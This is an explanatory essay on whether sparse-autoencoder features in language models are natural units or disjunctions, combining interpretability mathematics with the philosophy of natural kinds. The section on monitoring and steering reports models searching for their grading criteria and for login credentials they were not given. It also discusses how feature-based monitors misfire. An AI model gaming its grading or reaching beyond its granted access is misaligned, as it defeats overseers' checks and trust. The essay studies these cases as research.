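# Whether learned interpretability features are natural units of neural networks or disjunctions

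## Features, activation regions and what it means to be disjunctive

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Because a large language model contains no index of the concepts it works with, researchers look for features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity that occur with something recognisable in the text, such as a language, a city or a security flaw in code. Their most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, yields thousands or millions of candidate features for one network, each with a short label such as "mentions of coffee".

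A feature can have a single label without corresponding to one cohesive unit of the network. It may instead group things that have nothing in common except the label. Philosophers call a property disjunctive when only an "or" connects its instances, and natural when its instances resemble one another in ways that support explanation and prediction, though they disagree about what grounds the difference. Applying this distinction to a neural network requires some additional concepts.

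### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces a list of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is often in the thousands. This list is called the activation vector, and it can be thought of as a point in $d$-dimensional space. In layers that operate on each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons.

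Neurons are the obvious place to look for features, and some are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single coherent concept. Many others are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

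The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other, and when one is active, others look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together and interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four,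 as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

If superposition occurs in large models, neurons are polysemantic because each neuron's axis overlaps with many feature directions, and a tool that found those directions would find monosemantic units. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and point out that polysemanticity can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons.

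Bricken and colleagues show how with a small calculation. It assumes a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token.

- If the neuron fires on A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
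- If the neuron fires on A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens. Its average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The second loss is lower, so training favours a neuron whose firing condition is literally a disjunction. The network also has no cleaner set of directions for a better tool to recover.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. Its hidden units are called latents, to keep them apart from the features they are meant to capture. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the activation of latent $i$ on an activation vector $x$ as

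$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned bias, $b_d$ is an offset that all latents share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The latent fires if $x$ overlaps with $w_i$ by more than a threshold. Otherwise its output is exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from whichever of the $m$ latents fired:

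$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, the decoder direction of latent $i$. Training adjusts all these parameters to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The decoder directions need a fixed length because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ in proportion, lowering the penalty without making the activations sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Newer designs replace the penalty with a hard limit on how many latents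 may fire, or give each latent a learned threshold, but keep the same overall approach.

This loss doesn't depend on what the latents mean or on what the original network goes on to do with $x$. A latent lowers the loss if its direction removes more error than its activation adds in penalty. This seems to discourage disjunctive latents only somewhat. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error lacks the built-in preference for "A or B" that the one-neuron network shows, but that polysemantic and monosemantic solutions can sometimes reach the same squared error.

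Researchers label the latent afterwards. They collect passages on which it fires strongly, and a language model reads them and writes a short description. They can then score the description by how well it predicts the latent's firing on other text. According to *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, a good score shows only that the description separates text that activates the latent from text that doesn't, and leaves the latent's causal role untested. The label can also be incomplete. If one kind of passage activates the latent strongly and another activates it weakly, the strongest examples will all be of the first kind, and the label will describe only that kind. Bricken and colleagues suspected something like this in their own latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes their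 remark that some polysemanticity may be hidden in low activations.

### Regions in activation space

The activation region of a latent is the set of all points on which it fires:

$$A_i = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^d : f_i(x) > 0\}.$$

Text may never produce most of the points in this region. The activation vectors that real inputs produce form the occupied set, $O$. A latent's behavior in practice depends on the overlap $A_i \cap O$, the points in its region that real inputs produce.

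Such sets can be connected or convex, and islands illustrate the difference. A set is connected if you can walk between any two of its points without leaving it, and convex if you can always do so in a straight line. Every convex set is therefore connected. A round island is both connected and convex. A horseshoe-shaped island is connected but not convex, because the straight line between its two tips crosses the bay. Two separate islands, taken together as one set, are neither connected nor convex.

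The region and its occupied part can differ in shape. The ReLU encoder above has a convex activation region as a matter of algebra, yet the real activation vectors inside that region could still form two islands with nothing between them. (Strictly speaking, any finite sample of activation vectors is a scatter of separate dots. To call a sample "in one piece", a researcher has to decide how close two dots must be to count as joined, and that requires a similarity metric, a rule for how close two activation vectors are.)

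### Vehicles and contents

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two ways, and whether features are disjunctive depends on which is meant. Williams (2024) collects examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also apply it to curve detectors, which are parts of the network. Williams recommends a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that carries information, such as a neuron, a direction or a region of activation space. The content is what it represents, such as snouts or Los Angeles. On a paper map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

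Usage of "feature" still varies. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, which makes it a vehicle. Joshi and colleagues also define it as a vehicle, in their case a subspace, but leave open whether the subspace means anything. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead define features as functions of the input and reserve "direction" for the vehicle.

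A feature's content can be disjunctive when its vehicle is not, and vice versa. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is about as simple as a vehicle gets, but its content is a list. Conversely, a network might represent the full name "Los Angeles" and the abbreviation "LA" with activation vectors in two distant clusters that later layers treat alike. The content would then be one city, but the vehicle would have two separate parts. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Barez and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they warn that finding one direction that controls refusal (a model's declining of a request) does not show that the network encodes refusal only there.

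So we cannot tell whether a feature is natural, or disjunctive in any sense that matters to its user, just by checking whether its vehicle has one piece or two.

### Socrates, Los Angeles and three kinds of unity

Suppose a latent fires on every mention of Socrates or Los Angeles, and on nothing else. The question of whether it is one unit could mean at least three things.

One question is whether the latent has one region. The activation vectors from Socrates texts and Los Angeles texts might form a single cloud or two clouds with a gap between them. This question concerns the occupied part of the vehicle, and a researcher could try to answer it without reading any of the texts.

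The question could also be whether the latent responds to one kind of input. An observer's judgement about this depends on which similarities they think to check, so it can easily be wrong. Socrates and Los Angeles, for example, seem to have nothing relevant in common. Ronge and colleagues examined a latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, that was labelled "references to coffee" but also fires on "coffin". Judged by meaning, this is as odd a disjunction as Socrates and Los Angeles, but the latent responds to the token "coff", so its inputs are united by spelling. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that have no natural human description, so being unable to say what unites the inputs is evidence of a disjunction but not proof.

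Finally, the question could be whether the latent has one causal role, meaning that later layers use it in the same way whatever activated it. In the decoder equation, the latent contributes the same direction $d_i$ whenever it fires, for Socrates and for Los Angeles alike, and only the strength varies. Any other difference in its effect must come from the rest of the activation vector. The combination might raise the probability of "Athens" in one context and "California" in the other, in which case the latent would seem to have two causal roles. Or it might have the same effect in both, perhaps marking that a famous proper name has just appeared, in which case the apparent disjunction would have a use as a single unit.

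The "coff" latent meets this causal standard fairly well. Ronge and colleagues steered the model by raising or lowering the latent's contribution while the model generated text. They gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. Without steering, it wrote about a coffin. With the latent strongly suppressed, it used related words such as "casket" instead. The latent's effect on the output therefore depended on spelling, as its firing did.

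Another of their latents, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", is messier because it also fires on the word "exposure" in photography. When they suppressed it, the model stopped using the word in a passage about camera settings, but it also stopped recommending protective glasses in a passage about chemistry experiments, where the prompt did not contain the word. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the latent combines several concepts, the label is wrong or the steering misfired. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such effects occur.

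Whether "Socrates or Los Angeles" counts as a feature depends on how we define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions. The first, any function of the input, includes the disjunction. They saw this breadth as a problem, because cat and car seem to be features, while "cat+car" seems to be a mixture. The second, a property that humans understand, excludes anything networks discover that humans have not. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. This definition at least makes the question one about networks, but the one-neuron calculation shows why we can't assume that a learned neuron will represent a single coherent property.

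This stems from a disagreement about whether networks have a correct set of units at all. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers assume that they do without arguing for it. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the true one, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, a latent might be a good unit for some purposes but not others.

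Peng and colleagues make a mathematical case for natural units. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ feature directions from a fixed dictionary, that the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable, and that inputs combine the features richly. Then no other exact dictionary of this type can describe every input with fewer than $K$ active features, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least $2K$. They give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, the person needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk. A word for "Socrates or Los Angeles" would similarly need a second word to say which one is meant. The theorem gives a reason to expect sparse dictionaries to favour cohesive units, but only if activation vectors have the structure it assumes.

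### Why it matters for monitoring and steering

Developers already rely on these labels. Anthropic described one such use in its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers picked out latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, sampled transcripts from the model's training, and flagged those in which a latent's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the filesystem for the criteria for grading its work while a "strategic manipulation" latent fired. But the researchers had to discard whole clusters of transcripts in which a latent had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.

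For monitoring, then, it matters most whether a latent responds to one kind of input. An alarm labelled "Socrates" that also goes off for Los Angeles will waste the time of a reviewer who knows about the second group and mislead one who doesn't. Two separate regions in activation space would do no harm here if both contained the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

Steering depends more on a latent's causal role, which may not be simple even when its label is coherent. Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of the model with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code", using a transcript in which the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given. Turning the latent down reduced the searching, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused.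 In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely before refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic's researchers think the latent carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation, which have opposite effects on behaviour. If that is right, someone who amplifies this latent cannot tell from its label whether the model will become more reckless or more careful.

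## Philosophical accounts of natural and disjunctive properties

Whether a property's name contains an "or" depends on the vocabulary used. Anyone could coin a single word for "Socrates or Los Angeles", and in a strange enough vocabulary, "Socrates" would itself become a phrase containing "or". Philosophers have therefore tried to explain what is wrong with properties like "Socrates or Los Angeles" in terms of similarity, causal powers, geometry and whatever holds a group of properties together. Each approach suggests a different test of whether a feature is natural or disjunctive.

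### Grue and bleen

The standard example comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who published its best-known version in 1955. Pick a future time $T$. In the simplified form given in Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011), the two invented colours are:

- **grue:** green before $T$, or blue from $T$ onwards
- **bleen:** blue before $T$, or green from $T$ onwards

(Goodman's own definition depends on whether anyone has observed the object before $T$, but the puzzle is the same.)

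Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two hypotheses imply different things about how emeralds will look after $T$. Goodman called a property projectible if observed cases of it can support predictions about new cases. Green seems projectible and grue does not, and explaining this difference is his "new riddle of induction".

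We can't tell which properties are disjunctive from the form of their definitions, because that form depends on the vocabulary we start with. Our definition of grue contains an "or" and a date, but a person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define our colours in the same way. Green would be "grue before $T$, or bleen from $T$ onwards", and blue would be "bleen before $T$, or grue from $T$ onwards", so our words would seem odd and time-dependent to that person.

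The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992) argues in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that properties are no more disjunctive in themselves than classes are unions in themselves. For example, every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, but this doesn't make emeralds any less of a kind.

Redefining terms can also make a complex theory look simple. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that a scientist can combine all the hypotheses of a theory into one new symbol and write the whole theory as $\Xi = 0$. The theory then has a single hypothesis but is no simpler than before. Similarly, a latent with a two-word label may respond to a mix of unrelated things, and one that takes a paragraph to describe may respond to something cohesive that English has no word for.

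### Coordinates as a vocabulary

A network has no words for its activation vectors, but it does have coordinates. Suppose that $c$ is the strength of a cat feature, $r$ is the strength of a car feature, and two neurons have the activations

$$a = c + r, \qquad b = c - r.$$

Described in terms of the features, each neuron is a mixture. But we can also solve for the features:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

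The cat feature is a mixture if we describe the network in terms of neurons rather than features. There is no algebraic reason to prefer either description, just as there is no grammatical reason to prefer "green" to "grue". The particular coordinates are also partly an accident of training. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) note in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that if you train word vectors twice on the same data with the same algorithm, "cat" will point in a different direction each time, though a simple transformation relates one set of vectors to the other.

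The parallel is imperfect because a sum isn't an "or", although a threshold on $a$ comes close to one, since either a strong cat signal or a strong car signal will cross it. An invertible linear change of coordinates also preserves some facts about shape. It keeps straight lines straight, and it cannot join two separate regions or turn a horseshoe into a disc. The grue vocabulary is more disruptive, because it cuts the history of colour at $T$ and swaps the pieces.

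The bigger difference is that a network computes with its coordinates, whereas our colour words have no effect on emeralds. If a layer applies ReLU to each neuron separately, rotating the activation vector beforehand changes the result, so that step singles out the neurons' axes whatever an observer prefers. Where a vector passes only through linear maps, no axis is special in this way, because a matching rotation of the weights would cancel any rotation of the vector. Goodman's puzzle therefore means that anyone who prefers one way of dividing up a network needs a reason beyond its neat description, but it doesn't show that all divisions are equally good. The network's operations are a good place to look for such a reason.

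### Similarity and naturalness

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced projectibility to similarity. People expect similar things to behave alike, and they have what he called an innate flair for natural kinds. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without a built-in spacing of qualities like this, all stimuli would be equally alike and no habit could form.

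Quine used the notion of a kind to address an older puzzle about ravens. He held that a green leaf does not confirm "All ravens are black", even though that claim is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", because the non-black things are not a kind. Similarly, the passages that activate a latent may form a kind, but the passages that do not activate it usually will not, so an inactive latent should be less informative to a monitor than an active one.

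Applying Quine's account to features requires deciding whose standard of similarity to use. The inputs of the "coff" latent, for example, are alike by a network's standard but not by a human reader's. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. If so, a feature could be natural by the network's spacing of qualities but look disjunctive by ours. The network's spacing is hard to find, and Goodman and the physicist Satosi Watanabe both argued that similarity means nothing until someone specifies which respects matter.

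In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or nothing alike, therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority of properties are natural. Sharing a natural property makes things resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause.

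Naturalness in this sense comes in degrees. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would rank as far more natural than being "either negatively charged or part of a spoon". Lewis also allowed for intermediate cases such as being metallic, which can be fairly natural even if all metals share no single ingredient, because a close-knit family of properties underlies it.

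Perfectly natural properties are a matter for fundamental physics, so no feature of a language model will be one. The useful question is how close a feature comes. Lewis suggests a way to judge this when he considers defining natural properties by resemblance. He requires that the things that have the property resemble one another and that they don't resemble other things in the same way. A latent fails this test if, for example, the passages that activate it have nothing in common except being grammatical English, because they resemble most other passages just as much.

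Lewis gave naturalness several roles, and a property can fit one without fitting another. Dorr and Hawthorne's handout *Natural Properties* (2011) lists the roles separately, including that more natural properties have simpler definitions and make for more similarity. The "coff" latent has a very short definition in terms of tokens but makes for little similarity in meaning. Some philosophers also doubt that there is an objective scale of naturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes their view that ranking properties this way merely projects human interests onto the world. This doubt applies only partly to networks, because our interests determine which effects we compare but not whether two activation vectors have the same effect on a later layer.

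### Natural properties as convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors offered a geometric answer to Goodman. He pictures concepts as regions in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or temperature. He proposed that a natural property is a convex region of such a space. For example, if green is a natural property, every shade between two green shades should also be green.

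Grue fails this test in a space with one axis for hue and one for time. Let green run from 0 to 1 on the hue axis and blue from 1 to 2, and let $T$ be time 0. An object with hue 0.2 at time $-1$ is grue because it is green before $T$. An object with hue 1.2 at time 9 is also grue because it is blue after $T$. The point halfway between them, with hue 0.7 at time 4, is green after $T$, so it isn't grue. Green passes the test because it is an unbroken strip across all times.

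Goodman's speaker can reply by renumbering the hues from $T$ onwards, so that blue runs from 0 to 1 and green from 1 to 2. Grue is then an unbroken strip and green a broken one. Convexity therefore separates natural from unnatural properties only once the space is fixed. Gärdenfors uses human perception and judgements of similarity to fix it, while Scorzato uses measurement. A measurement of a real quantity gives a central value with a margin of error, which is an unbroken range. A quantity invented to make a theory look simple will not in general allow such measurements. Scorzato counts measuring grue at $T$ among the cases where physical law prevents them.

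For a feature, the natural choice of space would be activation space. The convexity criterion can then be too easy to pass, because every ReLU latent has a convex activation region, even if the occupied part of that region forms two separate clusters. Testing whether the occupied part is itself convex is more demanding, and researchers have devised scores for this. But that test can be too strict. Hue is circular, and a straight line between two vivid hues on opposite sides of the circle passes through grey. If a network arranges colours in a ring, the set of vivid colours will fail a test of straight-line convexity even though it is not disjunctive.

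### Clusters with a common cause

A fourth approach is to explain why certain properties keep occurring together. On Richard Boyd's account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that causal mechanisms hold together. Its members don't need a shared essence, and some may lack properties in the cluster. Muhammad Ali Khalidi expects members of a kind to share important properties, which support projection and explanation, and expects scientists to revise their categories until their members do. He also describes kinds as nodes in causal networks, where a few core properties cause many derivative ones.

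A feature would be a kind in Khalidi's sense if some core state of the network produced the rest of the pattern, so that changing the core changed the other properties too. A latent can pick out a cluster without meeting this standard. For example, two topics could appear together in the training data by coincidence, and a latent for the pair would then fire on a real statistical cluster that nothing in the network sustains. Freiesleben's definition of representation similarly requires that a part of a model activate on instances of a concept and that removing or altering the part change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence on individual units and found that many activated only weakly with their supposed concepts and did not share their functional role. That review doesn't settle whether latents meet the definition, since researchers developed latents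 because individual neurons were poor candidates.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) applies the accounts of Goodman, Boyd and Khalidi to whole language model systems, not to single features. Reynolds sorts systems by their sources of correction, such as records, tools or sensors, and asks whether this sorting supports predictions about where they will succeed. The proposed test, which would also suit features, is to fix the classification in advance and see whether, without further adjustment, it predicts new combinations of cases better than a rival. A feature label would fail this test if researchers had to rewrite it after every surprising activation.

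### Fodor's special sciences

All four approaches leave the difficulty that something can be unified in what it does and still take many physical forms. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses may all feel pain although their brains differ, so pain is unlikely to be any one kind of brain state. This became the standard example of multiple realisation. Philosophers have long disputed whether multiple realisation counts against pain being a natural kind, and the dispute also bears on neural networks.

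Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, thought that it did no harm. He was arguing against the view that psychology, economics and the other "special" sciences must eventually reduce to physics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The natural kinds of a science are the ones that appear in its laws. No law mentions being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, so that property is not a kind.
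2. Economics has generalisations about monetary exchange, such as Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good.
3. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive".
4. Such a description would almost certainly not name a kind in physics. Reduction requires a physical kind that matches monetary exchange as a matter of law, so economics does not reduce to physics.

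Fodor attributes the disjunction entirely to the physical description. He still treats monetary exchange as a legitimate kind, because exchanges have interesting things in common that physical descriptions don't capture. He admits that his definition of a kind depends on what counts as a law, that disputes about laws tend to be disputes about kinds, and that he knows no way out of this circle.

### Kim's jade argument

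Kim accepts multiple realisation but draws the opposite conclusion. He asks why, if pain and a wildly disjunctive physical property go together as a matter of law, pain isn't just as disjunctive.

His example is jade. People once took jade for a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. Suppose we test the generalisation "jade is green" on millions of samples and all are green, but we then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, even though every sample was a piece of green jade. Jade therefore fails Goodman's test of projectibility.

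If disjunctive properties were projectible, evidence about one disjunct would also support claims about the other. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) illustrates this with a medical case. Suppose 50,000 patients with arthritis have felt better after taking ibuprofen. Each of them is also a patient with "arthritis or lupus". If that property were projectible, the same records would confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus, whom nobody has examined.

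Probabilities show what the argument depends on. Let $L_1$ be "jadeite is green" and $L_2$ be "nephrite is green". Then

$$P(L_1 \text{ and } L_2) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1).$$

Samples of jadeite can raise $P(L_1)$ towards 1, but they cannot raise the probability that all jade is green above $P(L_2 \mid L_1)$. If the two minerals are unrelated, this is just our initial probability that all nephrite is green, perhaps 0.5. If we have reason to think that they get their colour in the same way, it might be 0.9. A disjunctive kind therefore supports induction better when its halves are more strongly connected. This is also why observations of African emeralds support predictions about other emeralds.

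The argument also depends on a sample skewed toward one mineral. If the millions of samples had included plenty of both minerals, "jade is green" would have been well supported. A label based on a latent's strongest activations can also depend on a skewed sample.

Kim adds a second argument, about causes:

1. Science groups things into kinds by their causal powers.
2. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. Otherwise pain would have powers that appear from nowhere.
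3. The states that realise pain in humans, reptiles and Martians have different causal powers.
4. Pain as such is therefore not a scientific kind.

There can still be separate sciences of human pain and reptile pain, just as there can be separate theories of jadeite and nephrite. People can go on using the concept of pain, but on this view no single property in the world corresponds to it.

The third step seems the weakest. Two states can differ in many of their causal powers and still share the ones that psychology studies. Under Kim's own principle, things belong to a kind *insofar as* their powers are similar, so a kind's members can be alike in some effects and unlike in others.

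### Replies to Kim

Fodor replied to Kim in a second paper, also called *Special sciences* (1997). As Block reports it, Fodor distinguishes closed disjunctions from open ones. Jade is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade. Pain is open because creatures made of silicon could feel it, even if none ever exist. Block objects that an open-ended list of realisers looks even less projectible than a list of two, so the distinction seems to strengthen Kim's case.

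Block also discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which rigidity is a multiply realised kind within physics. It appears in the laws of mechanics, yet different forces keep glass and ice rigid. Block defends Kim here too, arguing that the general laws concern ideal rigidity, which has a purely geometric definition and doesn't need realisers. Real rigidity does need them, but it is unclear whether any general laws apply to it.

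Block's own reply is more damaging because it challenges the assumption that the realisers are unrelated. Only certain structures could support thought, so the laws of nature limit how varied the realisers can be. Block calls this the Disney Principle, after the Disney films in which teacups can think. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also push different realisers towards the same behaviour. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each time they had to carry light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the image. Children learn fractions in different ways and end up with much the same understanding. In the formula above, these pressures raise $P(L_2 \mid L_1)$.

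But selection depends only on whether a thing performs its function. Block therefore expects realisers to resemble each other more in their general design than in their materials. If so, multiply realised kinds would support better predictions about function than about inner workings.

Another critic, Lawrence Shapiro, denies the premise that multiple realisation is widespread in nature, as Rosenberg (2001) recounts in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds Fodor's position ambiguous between an epistemological and a metaphysical understanding of the special sciences' autonomy. Talk of features is similarly ambiguous. People may need a label to understand a network even if the label does not correspond to any division in the network itself.

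### Features as unifiers

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think the purpose of features is to unify different things. The Golden Gate Bridge can appear in a model's input as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as a phrase in another language or as a photograph. Connecting all of these to one internal representation helps the model predict what comes next. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a feature to a human concept, which lets a person recognise one thing in many forms.

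Their main example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It fires on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages. Its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present, but it also fires weakly for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers fixed the latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced claims that it was the bridge.

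This is good evidence that the latent's decoder direction is related to the bridge, but weaker evidence that the latent is a single unit. The latent is specific to the bridge at its strongest activations, but its full range of activations is more mixed. The steering experiment tested the direction at extreme strength, which pushed the model far outside its normal range, and did not compare the latent's ordinary effects after a photograph with those after a sentence. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features.

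An old problem in philosophy is how to tell when a representation is mistaken. Suppose a latent fires on coffee and on coffins. It might represent coffee and fire on coffins by mistake, or it might correctly represent "coffee or coffin", and its firing pattern would be the same either way. One answer, taken from philosophers who define representation by function, is that training selects internal states for their useful effects. If training kept a state because it tracked coffee, then its firing on coffins is a mistake. The steering results for the "coff" latent suggest that training may have kept it because it helps spell out words. If so, its firing on coffins is not a mistake, and the latent has been mislabeled.

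In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory warns against expecting all content to have the same type of vehicle, arguing that some lies in directions in activation space and some in the distances between activation vectors. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, compare pairs of vectors, so they can use content that neither vector carries alone. If that is right, part of what a network represents has no activation region, so it makes no sense to ask whether its region is in one piece.

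Mallory also gives up an earlier requirement that different vehicles must have different contents, seeing no good reason to rule out redundancy. Two vehicles with the same content would then be normal in a representational system. But Mallory keeps the condition that a relation between vehicles represents something only if some operation in the network uses that relation. Evidence of such use is the same kind of evidence that separates a network's coordinates from Goodman's colour words.

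### When multiple realisation is a threat

People can mean several things when they say that a feature has many realisations, and only some of them count against it.

The photograph and the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge are inputs that *cause* the latent to fire, much as a burn and a bruise can both cause pain. They are not realisers of the latent, and varied inputs don't make the feature disjunctive if they all produce the same state with the same effects.

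The case of "Los Angeles" and "LA", with its two distant clusters of activation vectors, is closer to what Fodor and Kim had in mind. Let $x_1$ be a vector from one cluster and $x_2$ a vector from the other. A neuron in a later layer that reads the vector through weights $w$ responds only to the product $w \cdot x$. If

$$w \cdot x_1 = w \cdot x_2,$$

the neuron cannot tell the two apart, however far apart they are in other directions. If the same holds for every later part of the network that reads these vectors, they have the same causal powers from that point on, and even Kim's principle would put them in one kind. The two clusters would still fail Gärdenfors's criterion in that layer's activation space. That would be a reason to look for the unit in a later layer, or in how the network uses the vectors, and not a reason to deny that there is one.

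Perhaps more often, some later parts of the network would treat the two clusters alike and others would not, so the feature would be natural only for some purposes. Training rewards a model for predicting "California" after either name, so Block's argument gives some reason to expect both clusters to promote that prediction. It gives much less reason to expect them to have the same geometry or respond the same way to tampering. A researcher who found a steering direction using only the full name would have to check that it also worked for the abbreviation. Kim's Martian example also applies across models, since a second network could do the same job with quite different machinery.

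Kim's argument applies fully when the clusters have different effects and no common cause makes them vary together. Evidence about one cluster then gives no support to conclusions about the other, and the feature is disjunctive in the way jade is. A latent for Socrates and Los Angeles that had a separate causal role for each would be disjunctive in this way even if it had one decoder direction, one convex region and a one-word label.

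## What the encoder guarantees about the shape of an activation region

For the most common encoders, the encoder's formula determines whether a latent's activation region is in one piece, and the answer would be the same for a latent with random weights, so checking this would not show whether the latent captures a single unit.

### ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on half-spaces

The pre-activation of latent $i$ is the number inside the ReLU in the encoder's formula, $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i$. A ReLU latent fires if its pre-activation is above zero, and a JumpReLU latent fires if its pre-activation is above a learned threshold. In both cases, the boundary between firing and not firing is a hyperplane, the counterpart in $d$ dimensions of a straight line across a page. The latent fires on everything on one side of the hyperplane, a region called a half-space.

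Half-spaces are always convex. Suppose the latent fires on $x$ and on $y$. Any point on the straight line between them has the form $tx + (1-t)y$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and its pre-activation is

$$z_i\big(tx + (1-t)y\big) = t\,z_i(x) + (1-t)\,z_i(y).$$

This is a weighted average of two numbers above the threshold, so it is also above the threshold, and the latent fires there too.

The proof doesn't rely on any facts about the network, the training data or the label, so the convexity of a ReLU region is no evidence that the latent corresponds to a natural unit.

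### TopK latents compete

A TopK encoder computes the same pre-activations but keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Many versions, including the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), apply a ReLU first, so a latent fires only if its pre-activation is positive and among the $k$ largest. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on the pre-activations of all the other latents as well as its own.

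*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that the points at which a given set of $k$ latents has the $k$ largest pre-activations form a convex cell. A single latent's activation region is the union of the cells for all the sets that include it, and a union of convex sets need not be convex or even connected.

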